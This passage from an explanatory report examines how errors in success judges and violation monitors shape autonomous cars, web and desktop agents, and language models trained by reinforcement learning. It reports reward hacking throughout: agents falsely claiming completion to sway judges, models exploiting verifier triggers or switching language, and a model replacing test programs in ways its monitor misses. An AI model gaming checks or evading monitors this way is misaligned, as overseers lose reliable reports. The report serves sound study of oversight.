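Cruise then searched its past driving data and ran simulations to find out how often the same thing could happen. This took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare. The company estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would have one every 5 to 50 weeks. The report doesn't explain how the search picked out comparable situations. Cruise could start the search only after the accident, because until then it didn't know what to look for.

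Cruise changed the software and reported that an updated car would have stayed still in the same accident. It had already stopped driverless operations on 26 October, and it recalled the software in all 950 vehicles.

### Who noticed the school-bus violations

US school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus, while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove on too early, and at least three groups found out in different ways.

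On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) calls this the first known event of its kind and says the company found it through "field monitoring", but doesn't explain what that involves. In October, engineers were analysing a rise in the rate at which the cars passed buses with extended stop arms, so Waymo must have had some way to count these events.

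WXIA-TV, a television station in Atlanta, found another case and aired a video of a Waymo car passing a stopped bus, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025). The car first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA dates this incident to 22 September as well, but Waymo's recall report doesn't say whether it was the same event. The media coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Given how far the fleet had driven, the agency considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

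The Atlanta incident also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*. The district had documented 19 violations by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office (Topka, 2025). By late January it had documented 23, all recorded by cameras on the buses and reported to police (Education Week, 2026).

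These cameras provided an independent audit because they didn't rely on Waymo's sensors or models. But they cover only buses that have cameras, in school districts that check the recordings. Austin's staff began their review only after seeing the news from Atlanta.

The recall report doesn't mention the Critic, which may have flagged the violations, missed them, or been part of the field monitoring. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident and, for those it found itself, which internal process found them. Waymo's answers would give outsiders their first direct evidence of how well its monitoring detects a particular violation.

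### A car that tried not to block the bus

Waymo attributed the problem to a software release dated 20 August, not to a failure to detect buses. Its cars were designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road.

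The repair made the cars prioritize waiting for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo decided on 30 October to release it ahead of the normal schedule, and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, eight weeks had passed since the first known event, and the fleet had driven roughly 16 million miles in that time. Much of the delay came after Waymo had detected the problem, so a better detector could have prevented only part of it.

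In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it also declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, saying the recent fixes were sufficient.

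### Violations after the repair

The software fix did not end the violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Waymo assured the Austin district on 5 November that updates were in place, and the district's lawyer replied that five violations had happened since. Some of those five cars may not have received the update yet. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials also pointed to at least three incidents after the installation was complete.

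A later case had a different cause from the one in the recall report. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

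Here a person acted as the event detector and missed the event. The car had stopped correctly and sent the right query, so changing the weights it gave to blocking the bus and to waiting could not have prevented the violation. Waymo uses human judgement as one of the safeguards around its models, but in this case the car would have done better to keep waiting.

Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March while children were boarding, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the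 repair was complete.

That majority doesn't show that the cars got worse, because the fault had existed for only about two months before the repair, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. The fleet's mileage may also have changed, and school districts were now looking for violations. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

Judging Waymo's testing depends on what caused the later incidents. The recall report says that the repair passed validation before release, but not how Waymo validated it. If the cars were still driving on to avoid blocking buses, Waymo's validation failed to catch that the repair didn't work. If most of the later cases resembled the one on 12 January, the repair may have worked as intended, and the tests may not have covered mistakes by remote assistants.

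Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because someone has to record and report a violation before police can issue a citation. The first event Waymo found did not lead to one. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

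Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Human drivers break this rule too, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. A fair comparison would need the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many such encounters each of its cars had had.

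## Software agents rewarded by models that judge whether a task was done

A software agent operates a web browser, phone or desktop computer by clicking, typing and scrolling. It does everyday tasks, such as buying the cheapest cereal in an online shop or adding a line to a note. Developers can write a program to check whether the agent succeeded, for example by looking up the order in the shop's database. But every task needs its own program, and outsiders can't read a live website's database.

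Many developers use a vision-language model, called a judge, to determine from the record of each attempt whether the task was done. Like the visual reward models for robots, a judge is a success detector that works for many tasks.

*DigiRL* (2024) trained a phone agent on a judge's verdicts. The agent completed 68.2% of a set of Android tasks, compared with 17.7% for the best earlier agents. WebRL (2024) trained its reward model on the agent's own attempts so that the model would keep up with the agent's changing behaviour, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026).

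### Training an agent on live websites

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small vision-language model on real websites. The model first imitated 412 successful attempts by a much larger model. It then trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks, making roughly 54,000 attempts.

GPT-4.1 judges each attempt from the instruction, the agent's final answer, the latest screenshots, and a log of the agent's actions and the browser's responses. The agent receives a positive reward if the judge accepts the attempt and every response from the agent had the required format. It receives a negative reward if repeated format errors ended the attempt, and no reward otherwise.

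The agent tries each task several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the rewards for that task have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes every action in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the agent tries a task eight times, and an accepted attempt earns 1. If the judge accepts four attempts, each of those four has an advantage of 1. If it accepts only one, that attempt has an advantage of 2.6. False alarms therefore have the most influence on tasks the agent rarely completes, where an accepted attempt is also most likely to be a false alarm.

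*OpenWebRL* also discards any task for which all attempts earned the same reward, since there is nothing to compare. Format penalties aside, a task the agent always fails can therefore affect training only when the judge mistakes a failure for a success.

The table shows success rates on three benchmarks of tasks on live websites.

| Stage | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
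| Before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |

These gains are large, but the benchmarks also use model judges, so they are only partly independent of the training reward. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared several benchmarks' judges with a more elaborate judge of its own. The benchmarks' judges accepted more than 20% of the attempts that this judge marked as failed, and WebVoyager's was the most lenient. An agent that learned to get a passing verdict from GPT-4.1 without finishing the task might get one from these judges too.

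GPT-4.1's verdicts cost about $545 per training run, so Yang and colleagues trained a smaller judge to imitate them. The smaller judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new attempts, and an agent trained on its verdicts did as well as one trained on GPT-4.1's, averaging 68.3%. This agreement doesn't show how often either judge was right. For a similar system, *Weblica* (2026) compared its judge, GPT-4o, with people and found 88% agreement.

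An untrained model of the same size, Qwen3-VL-8B, was a much worse judge. The agent trained on its judgments earned higher rewards than the other agents but did substantially worse on Online-Mind2Web, which Yang and colleagues call clear reward hacking.

### How often judges are right

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges against human reviewers on 1,302 attempts by four language models at 351 web tasks. Six experts marked whether each attempt succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. A second reviewer labelled some of the attempts again and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases.

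The most precise of the 12 judges, GPT-4o reading a text outline of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. If a developer used it to select training examples, about three in ten of those selected would be failures.

The benchmarks' hand-written checks had higher precision (83.8%) but a recall of only 55.9%. One check rejected a correct answer about the national park nearest to Maine's largest city because the agent answered in a full sentence instead of just naming the park.

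Newer models do better on typical attempts. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts labelled by people. These included a hard set of 284, most of which the annotators had disagreed on.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 89% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 80% | 91% | 46% |
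| GPT-4o | 97% | 69% | 91% | 17% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 87% | 86% | 66% | 58% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%. With 43% of attempts successful, its precision was about 86%. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the same error rates would give a precision of about 48%. On the hard set, its accuracy was 69.7%, no better than rejecting every attempt.

A majority vote among the three best judges raised accuracy by only about one point, because judges tend to be wrong about the same attempts. This suggests that many of their errors are systematic.

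Cost also limits which judges are practical. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 but $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. They built this small judge by training an open model first on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on, then on false claims of success. Before this training, the model rejected only 14% of the hard failures.

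### Claims of success

Accepting an unfinished task made up two thirds of all judging errors in *OSReward* and was the most common error for every judge. In many of these cases, the agent had ended its attempt by announcing that it had finished.

*AgentRewardBench* gives several examples of judges misreporting what agents did. One agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge reported that the agent had applied the filter. Another agent, told to buy a box of cereal, put it in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge reported that the agent had bought it.

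Judges are prone to this error because they rely heavily on what the agent writes. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge received flipped only 5–7% of verdicts, about as many as change when the same judge is rerun with some randomness. But the text is also useful evidence, since accuracy fell by 7.2 points without it.

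A software agent writes part of the evidence its judge uses, unlike a robot arm, which can mislead a camera only through what it does. Training can therefore also reward the agent for writing things that make the judge accept a failure. This happened in *Gaia2* (2026), and adding a check on the style of the agent's output fixed the problem.

### Similar tasks and side effects

In other failures, the agent does competent work that doesn't match the instruction. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests for these using pairs of similar instructions. People wrote the pairs and recorded themselves carrying out each instruction on a computer. Swapping the instructions within a pair then turned two successful recordings into two hard negatives. In one recording, a person designs and exports a logo containing a pentagon, but the instruction asks for a triangle.

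The recordings are long, with a median of 121 steps. On the 528 harder cases, the best judge was GPT-5.5 working as a coding agent, which can search the recording and open individual screenshots. It accepted 72% of the successes and rejected 90% of the failures. When the same model was given all the material at once, it accepted 56% of the successes and rejected 81% of the failures. Qwen 3.6 27B, however, did better without tools.

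Harmful side effects are even harder to detect. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted an attempt even though the agent's record showed that, besides completing a project update, it had sent a message to an all-staff channel that the instruction hadn't asked for. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 rejected the attempt and identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of the 232 cases with a harmful side effect. The model may have rejected other attempts for the wrong reason.

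A separate detector for side effects would need to be much better than the one tested in *AgentRewardBench*, a small GPT-4o model that was right only about 7% of the time when it reported a side effect. An agent penalized on those reports would lose reward mostly for harmless actions.

### Does training increase the errors a judge overlooks?

The best evidence comes from *SeekJudge*, in which Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with four sources of reward in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks with hand-written checks. They also ran those checks on every training attempt, whatever the reward source, so they could see whether the judge's pass rate rose faster than the pass rate on the checks.

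The table shows the changes over 75 training steps for agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points and averaged over three groups of tasks. The gap is the judge's pass rate minus the pass rate under OSWorld's checks. The last column gives success on new tasks, also measured by those checks.

| Reward | Change in judge's pass rate | Change in checks' pass rate | Gap at start | Gap at end | Success on new tasks |
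|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checks | +16.0 | +16.0 | 0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 | 25.6% |

With CUAJudge, only about a sixth of the apparent improvement showed up in the checks. The judge passed fewer attempts than the checks did before training and many more afterwards, although the judge had not changed. By the end, at least 17.7% of attempts passed the judge but failed the checks.

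The gap doesn't count false alarms directly. If $a$ is the share of attempts that only the judge accepts and $m$ the share that only the checks accept, then

$$\text{gap}=a-m.$$

The gap can therefore widen because the judge accepts more failures or because it misses fewer successes. Wan and colleagues don't report the two shares separately or say which kinds of failure became more common.

The hand-written checks also make mistakes. In another set of about 1,000 attempts, they disagreed with a strong judge on 71, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from which sided with the judge on 48. But errors in the checks are unlikely to explain most of CUAJudge's 25-point shift, since the shift with SeekJudge was only 4.2 points under the same checks. Most likely, the agent learned behaviour that CUAJudge wrongly accepts.

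*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a judge that became less reliable without being exploited. In the robot task it judged, some failed attempts ended with the object hovering. As the robot improved, the share of these failures that the fixed judge accepted rose from 31.1% to 50.0%, although nobody had optimised the robot against that judge. This effect alone would not widen the gap in the table, because both pass rates rise equally if obvious failures turn into successes and overlooked failures stay as common as before.

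OS-Themis shows the drawback of strictness. It rejected many attempts that the checks accepted, and its gap changed little, but the agent also improved little. SeekJudge did best on new tasks, and it beat the checks by an average of 3.3 points across two agents. Its accuracy may not be the only reason, because it gives graded scores and rates individual steps, while the checks only pass or fail an attempt. Its scoring was calibrated on about 1,000 attempts labelled by OSWorld's checks, so it still relied partly on hand-written rules.

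### Making verdicts more reliable

Developers can improve a judge by asking it narrower questions. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) replaced a single verdict on a phone task with a list of conditions, each tied to a particular screenshot. An attempt had to meet every condition, and the judge assessed it five times to reduce random variation. The trained agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%.

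Asking the judge the same question several times helps less with systematic errors. ZeroGUI accepts an attempt only if several verdicts agree, yet *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a failed attempt that it passed. The agent was supposed to add a greeting to the top of a note, but the final screenshot showed the greeting below the original text. A judge that first wrote down the requirement that the greeting come before any other text rejected the attempt.

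Another approach is to correct the reward for the judge's known error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, using a judge that received only the instruction and the final screenshot. Success rose by an average of 12.6 points over the untrained agent, 5.1 points more than with the uncorrected verdicts. But an average error rate doesn't identify which attempts the judge got wrong, so a correction based on it would not fix errors the judge makes consistently on certain kinds of attempts.

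### Checking the software directly

The most important difference from robots is that a program can often read the final state of the software. In an example from *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent was told to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one, which looks almost the same in a screenshot. A program that opens the file can read the exact contents of each cell. This is like the simulator's measurement of the middle drawer, but it also works on real software.

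Such checks can also find changes that never appeared on screen. In *SCOUT* (2026), an agent had to change the permissions of some files, and the screenshots didn't show which files it had affected. The SCOUT system inspected the computer afterwards and found that the agent had also made hidden files containing login details readable by every user.

Judges were meant to save people from writing a check for each task, but a model can now do some of this work. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a system that inspects the application after an attempt and generates suitable checks. The table compares this system with a vision-language judge.

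| Benchmark | False-alarm rate, judge | False-alarm rate, VeriCUA | Recall, judge | Recall, VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

VeriCUA at least halved the false alarms on every benchmark without losing much recall. It reached no verdict on 18% to 30% of attempts. Counting these attempts as failures avoids rewarding any that failed, but it also leaves some successful ones unrewarded.

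A check that reads the state still has blind spots, because it covers only what its author thought to include. A check that looks for the right order in a shop's database would also pass an agent that placed the order twice. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* points out that such errors are systematic, since the check treats every attempt the same way.

Direct checks also require access, which developers have on their own computers and on copies of websites they run themselves. On the live sites where *OpenWebRL* trained its agent, developers can see only what the site shows a visitor, so they still depend on a judge.

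## Experiments that add detector errors on purpose

The systems described so far differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the detector's errors affected each outcome. Some researchers have therefore started with an exact detector and corrupted its output by a known amount.

### Errors that are equally likely everywhere

Suppose a certain behaviour leads to a violation with probability $p$, and the detector misses a share $m$ of violations and raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of all other cases. As with BADGR's collision labels, the probability of a report is then

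$$f+(1-m-f)\,p.$$

The first term, $f$, is the same for every behaviour, so it can't make one look safer than another. Statisticians call the factor in front of $p$ Youden's $J$:

$$J=1-m-f.$$

Gupta and Joshi describe the same effect in language-model training. Comparing each answer with its group's average removes $f$ and leaves the true signal multiplied by $J$.

Such errors shrink the differences between behaviours but don't change their ranking as long as $m+f$ is below 1. With 20% misses and 10% false alarms, for example, $J$ is 0.7, so a 40-point gap in the risk of a violation becomes a 28-point gap in the report rate. When $m+f$ equals 1, the reports carry no information, and above 1 the more dangerous behaviour looks safer.

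The right order isn't enough if the agent gains something by breaking the rule. Let $g$ be that gain and $c$ the penalty for each report. A harmless act costs $fc$ on average because of false alarms, and a violation costs $(1-m)c$, so the violation adds only $Jc$ to the expected penalty. It pays whenever

$$g>Jc.$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 1.5, a perfect detector would make each violation a net loss of 0.5. With 30% misses and 10% false alarms, $J$ is 0.6 and a violation adds only 0.9 to the average penalty, so each one yields a net gain of 0.1. Tripling the penalty would fix this but also raise the average penalty for a harmless act from 0.15 to 0.45, and the agent might then avoid useful actions.

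### A detector that fails in the rain

Now suppose the errors depend on the weather. A simulated car gains 1 point each time it illegally cuts across a lane, and loses 10 points if the detector reports it. The detector has a recall of 95% in dry weather but only 5% in rain, when reflections hide the lane markings, and it never raises a false alarm. Before training, 5% of the car's cuts happen in the rain. Overall recall is

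$$0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.05=0.905,$$

or 90.5%, which sounds adequate.

| | Dry weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cuts before training | 95% | 5% |
| Recall | 95% | 5% |
| Average penalty per cut | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Net result per cut | −8.5 | +0.5 |

If the car's policy can recognise rain, it will learn during training to stop cutting in dry weather and to cut whenever it rains. The detector hasn't changed, but its recall on the trained car's violations is 5%.

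A detector that missed 9.5% of cuts at random would have the same overall recall but would not cause this problem, because every cut would lose 8.05 points on average. A policy that couldn't tell rain from dry weather would face the same average loss and also learn to stop.

The blind spot is easy to overlook before training. Of 1,000 cuts, the detector would miss about 95, and roughly half of those would be in dry weather because most cuts happen then. Someone who looked only at the missed cuts might not suspect that rain was the problem. Calculating recall separately for each kind of weather would show it.

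A penalty above 20 would make cutting in the rain unprofitable. But if the detector also raised false alarms in 5% of harmless cases in the rain, $J$ would be zero there and no penalty would work. The Road Runner agent exploited a similar weakness when it learned to die in a corner where its Blocker failed.

### Flipped rewards for a robot arm

Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested random reward errors on a robot arm that had to move its gripper to a target position. Before errors were added, the reward depended on whether the gripper came close enough to the target. In one version of the experiment, they added false alarms by changing failure rewards to success rewards with a fixed probability. In the other, they added misses by changing success rewards to failure rewards. The arm could still learn with a very high rate of misses, but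 its performance dropped sharply as false alarms increased.

The value of $J$ alone can't explain this, since 50% misses and 50% false alarms both give a $J$ of 0.5. A likely reason is that successes are rare early in training. Suppose the arm is at its target in 1% of time steps. With 50% misses, it gets a reward in 0.5% of steps, and all of those rewards are correct. With 50% false alarms, it gets a reward in 50.5% of steps, and 98% of those rewards are false.

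A reward that appears with probability $q$ has variance $q(1-q)$, which is about 0.005 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The arm would therefore need about 50 times as much experience in the second case to detect the same small improvement. The two variances are equal when the arm succeeds half the time, and above that rate misses add more noise than false alarms.

Lin and colleagues argue instead that a false alarm encourages the arm to return to a wrong position, while after a miss the arm can still earn a reward at another correct position. This explanation fits systematic errors better than the random flips they used, which favour no position in the long run.

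The learning algorithm also made misses less harmful. It used goal relabelling, which treats the position the arm reached in an earlier attempt as if it had been the target. Training therefore included correct examples of success no matter how many real successes the detector missed.

Lin and colleagues then took this to an extreme by giving a reward only when the camera's observation exactly matched the goal image. Such a detector has no false alarms but misses almost every success, because two camera images are almost never identical. The arm would have received practically no rewards without relabelling, which turned about 45% of the training examples into successes. With relabelling, the method performed about as well as one that used the true state, and it learned to push a rope into a given shape.

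### Extra rewards on a game map

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested errors at fixed locations, which an agent can learn. Their agents followed written instructions in games with few rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. An exact detector rewarded the agent for reaching the state that each instruction described. The researchers simulated misses by removing some of these rewards. They simulated false alarms by keeping all of these rewards and adding a one-off reward of 0.1 at other locations, covering a chosen percentage of the map. The added rewards lowered the agents' final scores more than the missing ones did.

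This comparison makes misses look less harmful relative to false alarms, because a map has far more ordinary locations than rewarded ones. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 locations carry a reward of 1. Removing 20% of the rewards takes away 2 points, while adding 0.1 at 20% of all locations adds 20 points, twice what the agent can earn by following every instruction. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their games may exaggerate the effect of false alarms, because rewards in them are extremely rare.

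In the theoretical argument for this result, each reward is an estimate of how close the agent is to its final goal. A false alarm makes the estimate too high, which raises the upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one, while a miss leaves that limit unchanged. The limit covers only the worst case, so it doesn't determine how much worse a typical agent will do.

A real detector's errors can be harmful in the same games. In a navigation game, an agent with no extra rewards scored 24.9. Two reward models that compared the agent's behaviour with the instructions lowered this to 12.4 and 19.4. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

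Huang and colleagues then applied a stricter rule that gave each reward only once, required a high score, and reduced the reward for any instruction that the model detected too often. The two navigation scores rose to 37.5 and 33.6. In Crafter, a survival game, the same rule lowered both agents' scores, so being strict about false alarms doesn't always help.

### Wrong verdicts on arithmetic problems

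In May 2026, Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on the same task. They trained two language models to solve problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program called a verifier checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Since the researchers knew the correct answers, they could add any error to the rewards and still measure true performance. Both models started at about 20% correct.

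The table shows the share of new problems each model solved after 500 training steps.

| Errors added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
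| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with 50% misses. The systematic misses in the fourth row did almost no lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the formatting mark.

Systematic false alarms were much worse. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the models soon learned to give them. By about step 50 nearly every answer earned a reward, so the rewards no longer separated good answers from bad ones, and progress stalled.

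The two trigger words had different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" added the word and went on calculating, mostly correctly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Training reinforced this habit until the model could hardly solve any problems.

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues calculated what they call the conditional advantage of a phrase $t$:

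$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the phrase, and $A^*(y)$ is how much higher the exact verifier scores answer $y$ than the average answer to the same question. $C(t)$ is positive if answers with the phrase tend to be correct more often than others. The researchers trained about 60 models, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern.

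| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase with a negative advantage led to collapse. The model trained on "reason step by", a phrase from its instructions, ended up repeating those instructions without answering. A rarer phrase with a negative advantage tended to disappear before the model could exploit it. Phrases with a positive advantage spread along with correct answers, and learning then stalled.

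A lower error rate didn't always lead to a better result. When the verifier accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted both, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors push a model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

The effect on learning also depends on how reliably a trigger works. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so this blind spot had no effect on it.

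These experiments cover only one kind of arithmetic problem, and the added errors are simpler than the errors a real judge makes. The overall pattern held for a model with 32 billion parameters.

### A verifier that rejects every answer in English

In their most extreme test, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every correct answer that a language classifier identified as English. Almost all answers were in English at first, so the miss rate was close to 100% and $J$ was close to zero. The formula for evenly spread errors would predict almost no learning.

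Both models learned anyway, after a longer delay. A few correct answers passed because the classifier did not identify them as English, and training made such answers more common. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused the classifier to misidentify the language. The miss rate then fell quickly, and both models later improved at arithmetic.

The models could recover because they could avoid the error. If a verifier rejected every answer to a category of questions, changing the language or format would not help, and the model would learn nothing from that category.

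Avoiding the error can also have a drawback that the exact verifier doesn't measure. The verifier checked only the number, so it counted Qwen's Chinese answers as fully correct, even though a person who asked in English might not be able to read them.

Egashira and colleagues also tried switching between the faulty verifier and the exact one. For the errors that had stalled learning, using the exact verifier every tenth step was mostly enough to restore progress. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

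### Why violation detectors are different

All three studies tested success detectors, so their finding that agents tolerate misses doesn't carry over to violation detectors, whose misses give undeserved credit.

Qwen's switch to Chinese and the car's lane cuts in the rain have the same cause. Training moves the agent towards situations where the detector's errors benefit it. These errors gave Qwen credit for correct answers and let the car break the rule without a penalty.

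The noise from random false alarms carries over to a violation detector, but there it is worst late in training, when violations have become rare.

### Penalties for a model that cheats on its tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) come closest to directly testing a violation detector. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems, giving it 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing the tests. The model could cheat by replacing the test program with its own. A monitor checked for this, and the model lost 3 points each time the monitor reported it.

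The researchers made some monitors by flipping a share of the true labels at random. They compared these with two realistic monitors, each with its own systematic errors. One was a much larger language model that judged the code. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity.

The condition $g>Jc$ helps to interpret the results. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points before any penalty. At the stage when cheating typically began to spread, honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems and earned an average of

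$$0.5+0.35\times3=1.55.$$

Cheating therefore gained 1.95 points before any penalty. With a penalty of 3, it increased the expected reward when $J$ was below 0.65. The table applies this threshold to the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Monitor | Misses | False alarms | $J$ | Cheating minus honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | −0.45 |
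| Random errors, 70% accurate | 30% | 30% | 0.40 | +0.75 |
| Language-model judge, 86% accurate | 33% | 3.5% | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 49% | 9.6% | 0.41 | +0.71 |

The two random monitors in the table matched or outperformed the realistic ones, both at preventing cheating and at helping the model learn to program, even though on these figures the judge should have deterred cheating much better than the monitor with 70% accuracy. Each condition had ten training runs, and most runs with a realistic monitor still ended in cheating.

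This is probably because the realistic monitors' errors followed a pattern. The model learned to cheat in ways that the judge was less likely to flag, and the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers, so they evidently missed some of the same kinds of cheating.

Initial error rates were a poor guide to training results for another pair of monitors. The judge in the table and GLM 5.1, a more capable model, both initially had a recall of about 67% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The trained model solved 12.7% of test problems after training with the first judge and 19.4% after training with GLM 5.1.

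### Changing the penalty or dropping the example

If the penalty were halved to 1.5 points, cheating would still increase the model's reward even with a perfect monitor, because the gain of 1.95 points exceeds the penalty. In the experiments, small penalties and monitors with low recall did not reduce cheating at all.

Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, so that even slightly suspicious answers lost points. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped solving problems and produced useless answers that the monitor did not flag.

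The model had less incentive to cheat on easier problems because it could earn more reward by solving them honestly. Without any monitor, it learned to cheat in all ten runs on the hardest set of problems but only six of ten on the easiest.

Wong and colleagues also tried removing reported answers from training instead of penalising them. Even with perfect labels, the model learned to cheat in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as cheating only if it replaced the tests and did not solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so training still reinforced replacing the tests. A filter that makes no errors can therefore still fail if it lets through behaviour that resembles the violation.

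### Random errors in other violation signals

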